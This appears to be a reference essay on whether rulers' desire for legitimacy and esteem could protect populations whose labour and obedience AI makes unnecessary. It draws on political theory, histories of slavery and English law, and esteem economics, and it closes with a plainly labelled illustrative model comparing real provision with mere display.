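# Rulers' Desire for Legitimacy and Esteem as Protection for the Powerless

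## What hold people have over rulers who do not need them

Rulers generally want people to regard their power as rightful, and many also want to be admired for how they use it. Political thinkers have mostly explained this wish by its usefulness, since people who accept a government obey it more readily, pay its taxes and fight in its wars. Artificial intelligence (AI) could allow a ruler to need none of these things, because machines would do the work, bring in the revenue and supply the force. People living under such a ruler would have little to bargain with. The ruler might still want their good opinion, or someone else's, and that wish might give them some protection.

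A ruler here may be one person or a small group, either in government or in control of the AI systems everyone else relies on. A dependent population is a group of people whose welfare depends on the ruler's decisions but whose labour, taxes and obedience the ruler does not need. Leverage is the ability to influence a ruler's conduct by giving or withholding something the ruler wants.

### What subjects could withhold

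In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume asked why the many submit so easily to the few. He reasoned that because the governed always have the greater force, rulers have only opinion to support them. He thought this held for despots too, since a tyrant alone has only one person's strength. A Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his praetorian guard as men, through their opinions.

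Modern governments need people for much more than guard duty. Citizens do the work of the economy and the administration, pay taxes and serve in the army. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how humanity could lose its influence without a sudden AI takeover, traces much of the decent treatment of citizens to this need. A government that wants a skilled workforce and a motivated army has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. The paper cites South Korea and Taiwan as cases where autocrats' investment in education and the rule of law helped bring about democracy two generations later.

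Most of this leverage works without anyone organising a strike. Governments can collect taxes and keep order only because most people comply most of the time without being forced. Governments also depend on clerks, judges and police officers, who use their own judgement in applying the law and can refuse orders. Even a totalitarian ruler needs people to staff the secret police.

People can also revolt, and economists model this threat as a bargain. An elite chooses what share of income to hand over, and the people either accept it or rise up. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) sets out a version based on the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In it, the elite hands over just enough that people gain as much by accepting as they could expect from a revolt, given its dangers, so no revolution ever takes place. The paper's main example is Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor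 who introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the party whose supporters he was trying to win over. Across Europe between 1820 and 1938, governments extended the vote after signs of revolutionary threat.

In the same equation, s falls when R falls, and an elite that cares only about its own income has no reason to keep s from falling below a decent level. Promises do not help much, because threats of revolt come and go. A concession that a ruler offers while the crowd is in the street gives little protection once the crowd has gone home. People have dealt with this by turning concessions into institutions, such as the vote and constitutional rights, but those institutions also need people to uphold them.

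### How AI could remove that leverage

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken each of these supports. In the simplest case, once AI systems produce most of a country's output, they also generate most of its tax revenue, and the government loses its financial reason to keep people educated and productive.

A government today cannot badly mistreat the communities its soldiers and police come from, because the soldiers might overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Individual officers can also refuse to shoot. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance weaken both restraints, so Hume's emperor would no longer have to win over his guards. A government that can predict unrest can also stop a protest before it grows.

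If AI drafted statutes, interpreted them and decided cases, human officials would have fewer chances to soften a cruel rule. Rulers may well like this. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI officials do not build rival power bases or object on grounds of conscience, so long as someone controls them.

All of this could happen without a coup. Governments would adopt the AI systems because they are cheaper or because rival governments had adopted them, and elections might continue with less and less effect. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably, with low crime and efficient public services, but cannot change anything. In the harsher one, they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI-run industries outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Paying everyone an income out of AI profits would not restore people's hold over the government, since depending on those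 payments would give the government leverage over them.

Rudolf Laine, a writer on the economics of AI, had reached a similar view by looking at incentives. Scott Alexander summarises the argument in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Under capitalism, national power depends on a strong economy, which benefits from educated, mobile and fairly independent people. Those people then demand democracy, and later a share of the wealth. Cheap AI labour removes much of the pressure on governments to act for their citizens' good.

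Laine and Luke Drago extended the argument in The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays. They argue that powerful actors, meaning large organisations such as states and corporations, have only two reasons to care about ordinary people. People provide a return, through taxes or profits, and they affect whether the powerful stay in power, through votes or credible threats. The essays give the example of a Silicon Valley company that does its engineers' laundry. The perk may keep an engineer from leaving for a competitor, but the company would have no reason to offer it if it no longer needed engineers.

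Their main precedent is the rentier state, a country whose government lives on income from a resource such as oil and has little need to tax its people. Kulveit and colleagues also use this comparison, and it has reached policy proposals such as *Position* (2026), which urges legislators to pass a "token tax" on AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens.

The record of rentier states is more mixed than the theory suggests. Drago and Laine themselves quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per head from 1995 to 2014, and one autocrat ruled each country for decades from the 1970s. In Oman, under Sultan Qaboos, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 by 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, under Teodoro Obiang, infant mortality was still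 109 per thousand in 2010, down from 263.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference between the two rulers mainly to fear rather than character. They argue that credible threats of revolt pushed most of the Gulf monarchies, and Oman especially, into building welfare states. If they are right, Oman's ruler provided for his people because they had leverage over him, and a ruler with automated security forces would be free of that leverage. Norway, the other famous success, had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, so its people already had a hold on their government. Neither country shows that rulers treat people well when they have no need to, though neither rules it out. Drago and Laine consider the AI case worse than the oil case, because oil runs out and people have to pump it, while AI keeps improving and can also replace soldiers and clerks.

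Alexander is less gloomy. He thinks it fairly likely that governments will keep control of the AI companies and voters will keep control of governments. In that case, an electorate facing a class of immortal plutocrats could tax them, and would not need to depend on their vanity. The harder case is if voters can no longer constrain the people who control the AI.

### A ruler who wants to be thought good

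Both reasons Drago and Laine allow concern what people can do for or to the powerful. They concede that ordinary people might, at best, come to live on charity. Such charity could come from a ruler's wish to be thought legitimate, generous or great, which could in principle outlast any practical need for the people who benefit.

Alexander's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, in Astral Codex Ten, offers a joking version of this hope. It tells anxious readers that even if a few oligarchs end up owning the universe, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth, so at worst they will each get a moon in one of his galaxies. The joke leaves out why anyone would keep such a pledge once nobody could enforce it. But in his earlier essay Alexander allowed that AI might create enough wealth for even the poor to live like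 kings on a tiny amount of redistribution and some private charity. If so, even a weak wish to look good might be enough to make rulers provide for everyone else.

A ruler's desire for legitimacy and esteem can protect people only if the ruler has resources to spare. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to displace decision-makers who resist replacing people with AI, and Drago and Laine warn that a state which pays its citizens a basic income could fall behind one that does not. A ruler in close competition may want to be generous but lack the means. The protection also depends on a person, or a few people, being in charge. Drago and Laine's powerful actors are organisations, which cannot feel flattered or ashamed, though the people who run them can.

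A ruler may want a good name for instrumental or intrinsic reasons. Suppose she builds a hospital in a poor city. Her motive is instrumental if she wants the residents' good opinion because grateful people pay their taxes and do not riot. It is intrinsic if she just wants them to think well of her. As long as the residents can riot, an observer will have trouble telling which motive she has, and she may well not know herself. If she has machines that police the streets and fill the treasury, she loses the instrumental motive but may still have the intrinsic one.

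Much of the classic writing on rulers' desire for legitimacy and esteem concerns the instrumental kind. Hume granted that affection for a wise and virtuous sovereign has great influence, but he discussed it as an addition to authority and remarked that public esteem is no use to a man who does not already have a public position. The sociologist Max Weber used legitimacy to explain why some social orders last. He argued that belief in an order's legitimacy makes conduct more regular than self-interest or habit can.

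Power is legitimate when somebody holds it to be rightful, and it matters who does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes a descriptive use of the word from a normative one. Weber used it descriptively, calling a regime legitimate when the people in it believe in its authority, whether out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its legality. Philosophers such as John Rawls use it normatively, for a standard of justification that a government might fail even though its people believe in it. The political theorist David Beetham objected to Weber that people's belief in the legitimacy of power is not enough to make it legitimate, and that it must be justifiable in terms of their beliefs. Belief matters most for a ruler's motives, but it need not be the belief of his subjects. It may be enough for a king that his generals think he has a right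 to the throne, or that he thinks so himself.

Esteem is the good opinion others have of someone. Praise is only the expression of it, and a frightened crowd can give any amount of praise without feeling any esteem.

A ruler's audience is whoever's opinion the ruler cares about. It may be the subjects, or it may be peers, meaning other rulers and the few people the ruler regards as equals. Some rulers care about posterity. Alexander imagines historians millions of years from now studying the small number of people alive today, and he urges his readers to act with that scrutiny in mind. A religious ruler may answer to a god. Another possible audience is the ruler's own conscience, which may be the easiest to persuade. Of these audiences, only the subjects need protecting. A ruler who wants to impress peers might feed the hungry, but might instead build the largest palace on the continent.

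That difference in spending matters as much as the motive. Provision is spending that improves the real condition of a dependent population, while display improves only how that condition looks to an audience. The hospital is provision if it has doctors and medicine and treats whoever comes in. It is display if it is a handsome building with healthy people in the beds for the ruler's visit. An audience that never comes back may esteem the ruler as much for the display as for a working hospital.

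People disagree about whether secure power would make a ruler kinder or worse. To judge how far a ruler's wish for a good name could protect people, we need to know whether the wish lasts when the ruler needs nothing from them, whether it has ever protected people who had no other hold on those in power, and whether the ruler can satisfy it by keeping up appearances.

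## Why rulers justify themselves when obedience is assured

A government costs less to run if its subjects think it has the right to rule them. Beetham, in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), attributes this to a sense of obligation. People who accept a government's right to give orders will usually obey even an order they think is stupid, so the government does not have to persuade or watch them every time. If they stop accepting that right, the government may survive, but it needs much more force, which is expensive, and it has nothing else to rely on when force runs short. The communist governments of Eastern Europe depended in the end on the threat of Soviet invasion, and they fell soon after Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that the Soviet army would not come.

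Force is also a poor way to get people to do things well. A teacher whose pupils see no point in school spends the lesson keeping order and teaches them little. Poland's communist party was able to stop people from doing what they wanted, but it could not get them to cooperate with its economic reforms. President Wojciech Jaruzelski told *The Guardian* in 1990 that the party had tried such reforms repeatedly and had always met public resistance, whereas a government that people trusted could ask them for sacrifices.

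The legal scholar Christoph Engel and two colleagues found a small version of this effect in a laboratory experiment, which Engel describes in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Participants earned money at a tedious task and owed 30 per cent of it in tax, which went to charity. The more say they had over which charity got the money, the more honestly they paid. They seem to have valued that say mainly because it let them send the money where they wanted.

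### When a ruler can do without approval

All these benefits depend on the ruler wanting something from the people who obey. Beetham describes two situations in which the powerful can reach their goals even if their subordinates don't see them as legitimate. In one, they need continuous work but do not care about its quality, and they can easily replace anyone who drops out. Most historical slavery was like this, because conquest and trade kept bringing in new slaves. Early factories were too, until employers began to need better work and workers organised. Employers then had to accept collective bargaining. In the other situation, the powerful are so remote from their subordinates that they require very little from them. In many pre-modern states, ordinary people owed their duties to a local chief, so the state needed the chiefs but had no reason to care what most of the population believed.

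Slaveholding and the remote state each only partly match the situation of a ruler served by machines. A slaveholder could replace any one slave but still needed slaves. He is closer to an employer during a transition to AI, when people still do the work but a machine could replace any of them. The remote state is a better match for a ruler with a dependent population, because it needed almost nothing from the people at the bottom. But its peasants were also hard for the ruler to reach, and their local chief did need their labour. A ruler with automated surveillance and police could need as little from people as a distant king did, while controlling them as closely as a slaveholder did.

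AI could also make it cheaper to rule people who do not accept the ruler's right to rule. In *Public Constitutional AI*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2024) draws on Beetham to argue that AI systems with public authority need the public to see them as legitimate, because compliance otherwise depends on constant surveillance and the threat of force. This argument is strong while surveillance and force are expensive, but Engel expects AI to drastically reduce the cost of checking up on people, and to make enforcement nearly perfect where a system can block people from an activity until they prove they have followed the rules. He thinks governments might gain or lose legitimacy by using such systems. In either case, a ruler who had them would need legitimacy less.

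Beetham warns against assuming that only officials' loyalty matters. In Iran in 1979, repeated mass protests wore down the army's willingness to defend the Shah, so public opinion affected the regime through its own soldiers. Protests could not influence a regime this way if its forces were automated.

Slaveholders justified slavery even though they did not need their slaves' agreement, which suggests that rulers want legitimacy as more than a tool. They had Aristotle's doctrine that some people are slaves by nature, which later writers elaborated into theories of race. Beetham remarks that owners addressed these justifications to their own consciences, not to the slaves. Owners and slaves often had no common language, and the doctrine classed slaves as property, so owners had no need to convince them. The owners' wish to feel justified did the slaves no good, because the doctrine made owners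 feel easier about treating people as they did.

### Rulers as their own audience

Weber (1915), in *The Social Psychology of the World Religions*, offered a general explanation for this behaviour. He began with early religious communities, which assumed that people who were sick or persistently unlucky were possessed by a demon or had angered a god, and kept them away from feasts. Weber thought this practice met a very common need. Fortunate people are seldom content just to be fortunate. They also want to know that they have a right to what they have and deserve it more than others do. "Good fortune thus wants to be 'legitimate' fortune," he wrote, and he counted power as a kind of fortune, along with honour, possessions and pleasure. Religion had long supplied rulers and the rich with what he called a theodicy of good fortune, an explanation of why a just order had favoured them.

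Weber's account would apply even if the unfortunate were of no use to the fortunate and were not listening. In *King John's Christmas cards*, the British political scientist Rodney Barker (2001) develops the idea into a theory of self-legitimation, or how rulers justify their power to themselves and their own circle. The title refers to an A. A. Milne poem in which the friendless king's only Christmas cards are from himself. Barker argues that rulers are the main audience for much of their own ceremony and building. Their close associates come second, and the public matters far less.

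Barker's best evidence is how much of rulers' self-justification the public never saw. Henry III of England spent the equivalent of two years' royal income on Westminster Abbey, partly to link his kingship with the royal saint Edward the Confessor. Very few of his subjects were likely to take in the message, and Barker suggests that it may have mattered most to Henry himself. Richard II used a portable painting, the Wilton Diptych, in his private prayers as assurance that heaven protected his rule. Saddam Hussein had many palaces, but ordinary Iraqis got inside them only when the regime brought them in to deter American and British air raids. Barker's 2006 lecture, *Should we take our leaders as seriously as they take themselves?*, adds the Chinese emperors, who went to the most elaborate sacrifice of the year in a procession hidden from the public. Barker also quotes Paul Veyne, the historian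 of Roman public giving, who remarked that a king displaying his majesty "wants to satisfy himself" and has little idea how the display affects anyone watching.

One could reply that secrecy is itself a message to the public. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued that medieval priests showed the peasants their place by withdrawing behind a screen to celebrate mass. Barker plausibly answers that a priest who only wanted to shut people out could have gone behind the screen, waited a while and come back. Instead, he performed an elaborate ritual that only other clergy and servants of the altar could see.

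Barker does not examine rulers' motives directly. He observes that rulers of every kind regularly spend time and money justifying themselves, and infers that they need to. He calls this a hypothetical explanation of observed behaviour and does not mean it as a basis for prediction. But saying whether the need would persist in a ruler with no practical use for anyone's approval requires a prediction, because all the rulers he observed had such a use. Henry needed barons and bishops, and Saddam needed officers. Barker says that rulers have to justify their power to their immediate staff as well as to themselves. He cites T. H. Rigby, a scholar of communist systems, who argued that a regime secure enough to ignore its subjects' opinion still needs its officials to believe in it.

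Rulers may also benefit from believing in their own right to rule. Barker thinks this belief helps them give orders with confidence, and he discusses accounts of 1989 in which the communist governments fell because their leaders had lost it. Critics of those accounts reply that popular protest had destroyed the leaders' confidence, or had already beaten them. On either view, a governing group that doubts itself is in danger. A ruler whose officials were machines would have less to fear from doubt, and so less of this reason to keep up the ceremonies.

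That would leave only the ruler's own comfort, and perhaps the opinion of a few companions. Barker quotes the political scientist Inis Claude, who wrote that people in power "cannot comfortably regard themselves as usurpers or tyrants". This seems right about most people, and the slaveholders' theories fit it well. The wish to feel justified would probably outlast the need for obedience, at least in many rulers, though nobody has yet observed a ruler who didn't depend on other people.

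### Blaming the people at the bottom

A ruler can have this wish and still do nothing for his subjects. Henry's abbey and Saddam's palaces had nothing to do with how their subjects lived, so they were neither provision nor display.

In Weber's account, the fortunate man wants to believe both that he deserves his position and that the less fortunate deserve theirs. Barker quotes another passage, from *Economy and Society*, in which Weber says that the favoured person feels a never-ceasing need to see the other's disadvantage as "being brought about by the latter's 'fault'". Weber treats these beliefs as parts of a single need. A ruler who feels uneasy about the gap between himself and his subjects can reduce the unease by improving their lives or, more easily, by deciding that they have only themselves to blame.

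Comfortable people have used respectable theory to justify the suffering of the poor before. Beetham describes how classical political economy treated factory workers as "hands" who supplied a commodity called labour. In this theory, want, disease and starvation would reduce any excess supply. An employer who believed this could see hungry families near his mill and conclude that the market was correcting itself. A ruler could just as easily blame people who have lost their work to machines, saying that they contribute nothing, live on wealth other people created, and ought to be grateful for whatever they get.

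Rulers who mostly talk to one another are more likely to believe such things. Barker warned in his lecture that insulated rulers can become messianic and careless of other people's wishes and welfare. One of his examples, much milder than a tyranny, is the European Commission, whose members all resigned in 1999 amid charges of corruption and incompetence. Barker thinks the Commission had a sense of its own legitimacy and a high opinion of itself, which did not depend on citizens or their representatives. He quotes an official who said that what counted was one's image of oneself and of the policy, while outside influences "do not weigh (very much)". In a democracy, Barker adds, citizens can at least shout, though they may have to shout very loudly.

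### Holding rulers to what they profess

The protection subjects get from a ruler's justification therefore depends largely on how it describes them. If he claims to rule for their benefit, they can object when they do not benefit. Beetham thinks that every claim to rightful power limits the person who makes it, because he has to respect the principle he relies on. Someone who rules in God's name has to defer to religious tradition, and someone who rules in the people's name takes a risk if he ignores strong popular opinion. These limits do not always help subjects. A party that claims special knowledge of what workers need cannot let workers speak for themselves, because they might disagree with it.

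In *Roll, Jordan, Roll*, his history of slavery in the American South, the historian Eugene Genovese gave a famous account of subordinates using a ruler's claims. *A Nettlesome Classic Turns Twenty-Five* (Johnson, 2001) sets out his argument and then attacks it. Between 1831 and 1861, as the antislavery movement grew, a group of reforming slaveholders tried to make slavery more humane and politically safer. Owners denounced cruelty, described feeding and clothing their slaves as a duty and a burden, and spoke of one family, "black and white". Genovese called this outlook paternalism and believed the owners were sincere. In his view, they "desperately needed the gratitude of their slaves" to think of themselves as moral people, and they felt betrayed when the slaves left at the end of the Civil War.

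If Genovese is right, the owners' need gave slaves some leverage. According to a passage from the book, reproduced in Civil War Memory's *Genovese In The Classroom* (2006), paternalism presented forced labour as a fair return for the master's protection and direction. This implied that the master owed slaves protection, and they could come to treat what he owed them as a right. Xaq Frohlich's *Race and Culture* highlights the example of slaves appealing to their owner to get rid of a harsh overseer. The owner could enjoy being a protector if he agreed, but had to find some other way of thinking well of himself if he refused.

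Other historians thought the masters' outlook contributed less to whatever independence slaves had. As The New York Review of Books recounts, Herbert Gutman emphasised close families and John Blassingame the distinctive culture of the slave quarters. Genovese himself thought the paternalist bargain also did slaves serious harm. In his view, a slave who complained about one overseer, or even attacked him, was treating slavery as a problem between particular people on a particular plantation. Such acts strengthened the masters' authority, he thought, and diverted anger that might have gone into a general revolt.

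Johnson doubts that there was much of a bargain, and concludes that "the slaveholders were liars." He notes that owners tended to express their tenderest feelings in letters to other white people, about slaves who had died or run away. He reads much of paternalism as a pose that slaveholders adopted for one another. He also quotes an owner who boasted in 1838 that he governed without the whip, by telling his slaves that he would sell them if they did not behave as he wished. Owners could therefore talk of a family black and white while controlling the black part of it by threatening to break it up.

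He also rejects the idea that slaves had consented to their masters' view of the world. Compared with the Caribbean, the American South had more white people for each slave, smaller and more scattered holdings, and a large federal state committed to putting down revolts. This balance of force alone could explain why there were few large uprisings. Genovese thought small acts of resistance propped up the system, but Johnson thinks they taught slaves whom they could trust. Those who escaped north also carried their scars and stories to people who could help end slavery, so the claims masters made did them the most damage among people they did not control.

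Johnson shows convincingly that the masters' self-image did little to restrain them, but less convincingly that they had no need of one. A man who writes to his neighbour about his grief for a dead slave wants somebody to think him kind, and Johnson gives no reason to suppose that he never wanted to think so himself. Slaves could use that wish to win concessions that mattered little to the owner, such as replacing an overseer, but not to make him give up the power to sell people.

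### Law and public promises

E. P. Thompson, a Marxist historian, found a stronger form of the same constraint in eighteenth-century English law. *Whigs and Hunters* is about the Black Act, which Parliament passed in 1723 against poachers who blackened their faces as a disguise. The Whig politicians who governed Britain used the law to protect their own property, but Thompson argued that governing through law also restricted them. The law could make their power look legitimate to the public only if it seemed impartial, and it would not seem impartial for long if the courts never enforced it against powerful people.

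Many of Thompson's colleagues on the left heard this as praise for the rule of the rich and treated him as an apostate. *An Unqualified Human Good* (Cole 2001) defends him by arguing that his claim was modest. Thompson was distinguishing rulers who can do whatever they like from rulers constrained by legal rules, wherever the rules come from and whatever they contain. Someone facing a harsh law can at least argue that it does not apply to him, but that argument is no use against a ruler who follows no rules.

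Rulers could appear fair without giving up much, though. A review of Thompson's book and a companion volume of essays on crime in The New York Review of Books describes how the ruling class kept the law serving its own interests without offending the public's sense of justice. The ruling class used "shrewd tokenism", occasionally applying the full rigour of the law to one of its own members. Hanging just one could lend credibility to laws that mostly fell on the poor.

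The political scientist James Scott's *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* extends the idea to several societies, drawing on American slavery, Russian serfdom and caste in India. Scott called what the powerful and the weak say in front of each other the public transcript, and what either says out of the other's hearing the hidden transcript. When an elite justifies its privileges in public, it gives its subordinates a relatively safe way to complain. A serf who says that a good lord would not let his people starve accuses his lord of something serious without questioning anyone's right to be a lord. He can say this even if he doesn't believe the official story. The blog Thought Provokers quotes Scott's rule, "the more menacing the power, the thicker the mask", which also gives rulers a reason to distrust praise from people they frighten.

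People complain only if they think it might work. A reader's comment on Understanding Society's *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009) summarises the political theorist Timothy Mitchell's critique of Scott's earlier work. Mitchell argued that Scott saw too much resistance and too little resignation in peasants' small acts. On this view, peasants may know that the powerful are exploiting them and put up with it because they think it inevitable. A population that could neither strike nor revolt would have more reason to be resigned than any peasants Scott or Mitchell studied.

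### The need for labour and order

Every ruler in these histories needed something from the people who held him to his word. Genovese states outright that slavery depended on its victims' willing reproduction and productivity. Another writer in The New York Review of Books describes master and slave as each trying and failing to end his dependence on the other. The Whigs needed the public to tolerate them. An owner who dismissed a brutal overseer may have wanted to live up to his idea of himself, or he may have noticed that frightened, injured people pick less cotton.

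A comparison between kinds of slavery gives some reason to suspect that masters spoke of duties towards their slaves out of economic interest in cotton, once slaves became harder to replace. Beetham's slaveholders could replace their slaves through conquest and trade, and he finds that they did not need a legitimate relationship with them. The United States banned the import of slaves from 1808, so by the time of Genovese's reformers, owners depended on the survival and the children of the people they already held. Genovese's masters, unlike Beetham's, spoke of duties towards their slaves. The comparison does not settle the matter, because the antislavery movement grew in the same decades and could also account for the change in tone.

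The methods that gave complaints their force also depended on the ruler's need for people's work. Scott lists the ordinary weapons of people who cannot risk open defiance, including foot-dragging, feigned ignorance, desertion, pilfering, sabotage and slander. He argues that when a whole class uses them, the combined effect can be far larger than any single act would suggest. An owner who broke his promises could expect slow work and missing tools, so he had reason to keep his word whether or not his conscience troubled him. Foot-dragging achieves nothing against a ruler who wants no work from anyone, and desertion might even save him money. Slander would still threaten him, but only if he cared what people said and it reached someone whose opinion he valued.

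## How a wish for esteem turns into provision

A ruler who cares what people think of her can respond in several ways, and treating her subjects better is only one of them. The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit have worked out in detail what a person has to do to win esteem. *The Hidden Economy of Esteem* (2000) begins with a street that everyone would like to keep free of litter. Brennan and Pettit argue that a norm can keep it clean without anyone scolding litterers. People dislike having others think badly of them, so a neighbour can punish a litterer just by looking out of the window. This answers the many social theorists who doubted that a norm could work, because people who won't bother to keep the street clean won't bother to scold each other either.

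The neighbour gives up nothing by disapproving in this way, so disapproval is an attractive sanction for people who have no other, such as a dependent population with no labour to withhold.

### An attitude nobody can order

In this account, esteem is a judgement, and people cannot form judgements at will. Someone who offers to think well of you in return for a favour can therefore deliver only kind words. Nobody can buy esteem, command it or pass it on to a friend.

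A ruler may still be able to win esteem by deception. Brennan, in *Self-esteem and social esteem* (2020), imagines a speaker who overhears a colleague calling his seminar paper mediocre. When the same colleague praises the paper over drinks, the speaker can hardly enjoy the praise. In a second version, the colleague sincerely admires the paper, and only the speaker has noticed a serious mistake in it. The speaker might well enjoy this praise. A ruler who impresses visitors with a sham hospital can enjoy their admiration in the same way.

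People have some choice over what Brennan and Pettit call esteem services: paying attention to someone's work, praising them to others and associating with them. A dependent population could in principle withhold all of these. A ruler could also pay for them or compel them, but they lose most of their value once the audience knows they were bought or forced. For example, a publisher who pays a famous professor to recommend a book needs readers not to find out about the payment.

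### Performance, publicity and comparison

According to Brennan and Pettit's later book, *The Economy of Esteem* (2004), how much esteem people get depends partly on their performance, the publicity it receives and how they present themselves relative to others.

Frank and Pettit (2018) argue in *Corporations in the Economy of Esteem* that people give esteem for reliable dispositions, such as a readiness to help whether or not they benefit, rather than for single good deeds. By that standard, a ruler who feeds the hungry one winter and neglects them the next should not pass for generous. This would help a dependent population if observers judged character carefully. But Frank and Pettit cite a well-established finding in psychology that people attribute behaviour to a stable personality even when the situation explains it just as well. One well-timed gift may therefore earn a ruler a reputation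 for kindness.

The audience also has to value provision for the powerless. Frank and Pettit mention honour among thieves, which may make theft more common. If the people whose opinion a ruler cares about admire conquest or cathedrals, her wish for esteem will lead her to pursue those instead.

Being seen can change how people behave. Brennan describes a study of women's public lavatories in New York, where about 40 per cent of the women washed their hands when they were alone and about 80 per cent did when someone else was there. He uses it to argue against Adam Smith's view that people want to deserve approval even more than they want to get it. A woman who cared mainly about being clean would wash her hands either way, just as a ruler who cared mainly about being good would look after people in places no visitor ever reached. Brennan's evidence suggests that this is a lot to expect of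 rulers.

According to Brennan and Pettit (2004), in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, the incentive to behave well generally grows with the chance of being observed and with the size and quality of the audience. By quality they mean how attentive and discerning the audience is and how much esteem its members enjoy. But people try to secure a large audience for their successes, a small one for their failures, and silence from their critics. A ruler who controls the roads, the cameras and the network can achieve much of this, while an academic can only hope for it.

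A ruler can also keep her name off anything that might go wrong. Walter Scott published his first novel anonymously, reportedly because he feared for his reputation as a poet, and could have quietly stopped writing novels if it had failed. Similarly, a ruler can put an official in charge of a doubtful relief programme and claim it as her own if it works.

People judge one another largely against what is normal. Someone who clears litter from the pavement wins much more admiration on a street where nobody else does it than on one where everyone does. Frank and Pettit point out that honesty earns little credit among monks and a good deal among politicians. As more people do the admirable thing, each has to do more to stand out. Brennan called this the "tidal character" of esteem in a talk that the Duke Chronicle reported in *Brennan talks of esteem, not money* (2003). A virtue can also become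 an obligation. Frank and Pettit suggest that early recyclers won admiration, and that once recycling was common, people who did not recycle felt ashamed.

A ruler without rivals has nobody whose better conduct would raise the standard she is judged by. Brennan and Pettit observe that academics with weak research records like to argue that teaching matters more, or compare themselves with a less impressive group. A sole ruler has even more freedom to choose her standard. She can compare herself with a cruel predecessor, or with the famine that would supposedly follow if she were gone, and look generous for doing very little. If her subjects compared her with her own past instead, each improvement would become the new minimum, and she would lose esteem by taking it away. That would protect them fairly well, but only if they remembered the earlier years and could talk about them.

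Rulers competing for esteem could push one another to provide more or to build higher towers. Brennan and Pettit warn that competition for publicity in particular can leave everyone spending more for the same amount of esteem.

### Wanting esteem too openly

The philosopher Jon Elster wrote that "nothing is so unimpressive as behaviour designed to impress". If a ruler opens an orphanage only because cameras are present, the orphanage is poor evidence that she cares about orphans. Brennan and Pettit accept this up to a point, but note that it applies much more to virtues than to abilities, since a pianist who is obviously showing off may still play brilliantly. A ruler can therefore openly seek esteem as a competent provider, because a falling death rate is impressive whatever her motives, but she has to be more careful if she wants people to think she is kind.

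Even then, a vain person often loses little esteem. Brennan and Pettit suppose that Oskar Schindler, who saved Jewish workers from the Nazi death camps, may have done it partly because he couldn't bear their low opinion of him. They would still rank him far above a less vain man who did nothing. People can also hide the motive. In a television comedy described in Nautilus, Larry David is annoyed to learn that Ted Danson gave money for a whole wing anonymously but let people find out.

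Brennan and Pettit's 2004 paper offers some mathematical support for Danson's method. In their model, a good deed earns more esteem when the person had little reason to expect a witness. If P is the chance of being observed, the esteem earned when observed falls linearly from A, when P is close to zero, to B, when observation is certain. Expected esteem is then P × (A − (A − B)P). With A = 10 and B = 2, certain observation yields 2 units, while expected esteem peaks at about 3.1 units when the chance is 62.5 per cent. In that case, a person does best by doing good works that others have a fair chance of discovering. A ruler who followed this advice would provide real help without advertising it, but the same privacy would also protect a ruler who provided nothing.

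A ruler might be generous without calculating how much esteem it will bring her. Frank and Pettit think it often pays to behave well by habit and to reconsider only if esteem starts to slip. They compare the desire for esteem to a cowboy who lets his cattle go their own way and steps in only when one strays. A ruler's generosity could run on habit for decades. But it would be secure only as long as she noticed when people began to think less of her, and a ruler surrounded by flatterers might not notice.

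### Subjects whose opinion does not count

*Helvétius's challenge* (Blank, 2019), a study of the eighteenth-century French philosopher Claude-Adrien Helvétius, describes two exceptions that Brennan and Pettit make to their claim that the desire for esteem usually supports good behaviour. People have little reason to care what their victims think of them if the victims do not know who harmed them, or if the victims are subjugated. A dependent population is subjugated almost by definition. The theory therefore implies that a ruler's wish for that population's esteem is unlikely to protect it, and that it has more hope of protection if the ruler wants the esteem of people he or she does not dominate.

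Helvétius doubted that anyone wants esteem for its own sake. He imagined beings who could spread a person's fame to other inhabited worlds, and thought everyone would rather be famous at home, because compatriots can do things for them. On this view, a ruler who needed nothing from anyone would stop caring what anyone thought. Frank and Pettit's examples are evidence against Helvétius's view. People are embarrassed if a stranger in the next car sees them picking their nose, and holders of public office worry about their reputations after death. These examples make it hard to believe that people want esteem only for what it brings them, though we can infer little from the first about whether a ruler would give up something she badly wanted in order to avoid embarrassment.

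### A model of provision and display

The following model is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. A ruler has a fixed sum to spend on winning esteem from an audience that cares how her subjects live. The audience sees their real conditions with probability p, and otherwise sees only what she displays. A unit of real improvement costs c and earns one unit of esteem if the audience sees it. A unit of apparent improvement costs d and earns one unit of esteem if the audience is fooled, but the ruler loses k units of esteem if it isn't.

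Each pound spent on provision earns p/c on average, and each pound spent on display earns (1 − p − kp)/d. Provision is the better buy when the first figure is larger, which works out as:

p > 1/(1 + k + d/c)

Suppose a working hospital costs twenty times as much as a convincing imitation. If exposure only means that the imitation brings the ruler no esteem (k = 0), she does better to build the real hospital only when the audience sees real conditions more than about 95 per cent of the time. If exposure loses her ten times the esteem she hoped for (k = 10), the threshold falls to about 9 per cent.

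| Esteem lost per exposed unit (k) | Threshold for p if provision costs 20 times as much as display | Threshold for p if they cost the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 50% |
| 1 | 49% | 33% |
| 10 | 9% | 8% |

The cost of real improvement strongly affects the ruler's choice when exposure is painless, but hardly affects it when exposure is humiliating. With k at 10, display loses esteem on average once p exceeds one in eleven, so the ruler would not want it even if it were free. In this model, raising the embarrassment of being caught faking would therefore protect a dependent population better than lowering the price of hospitals.

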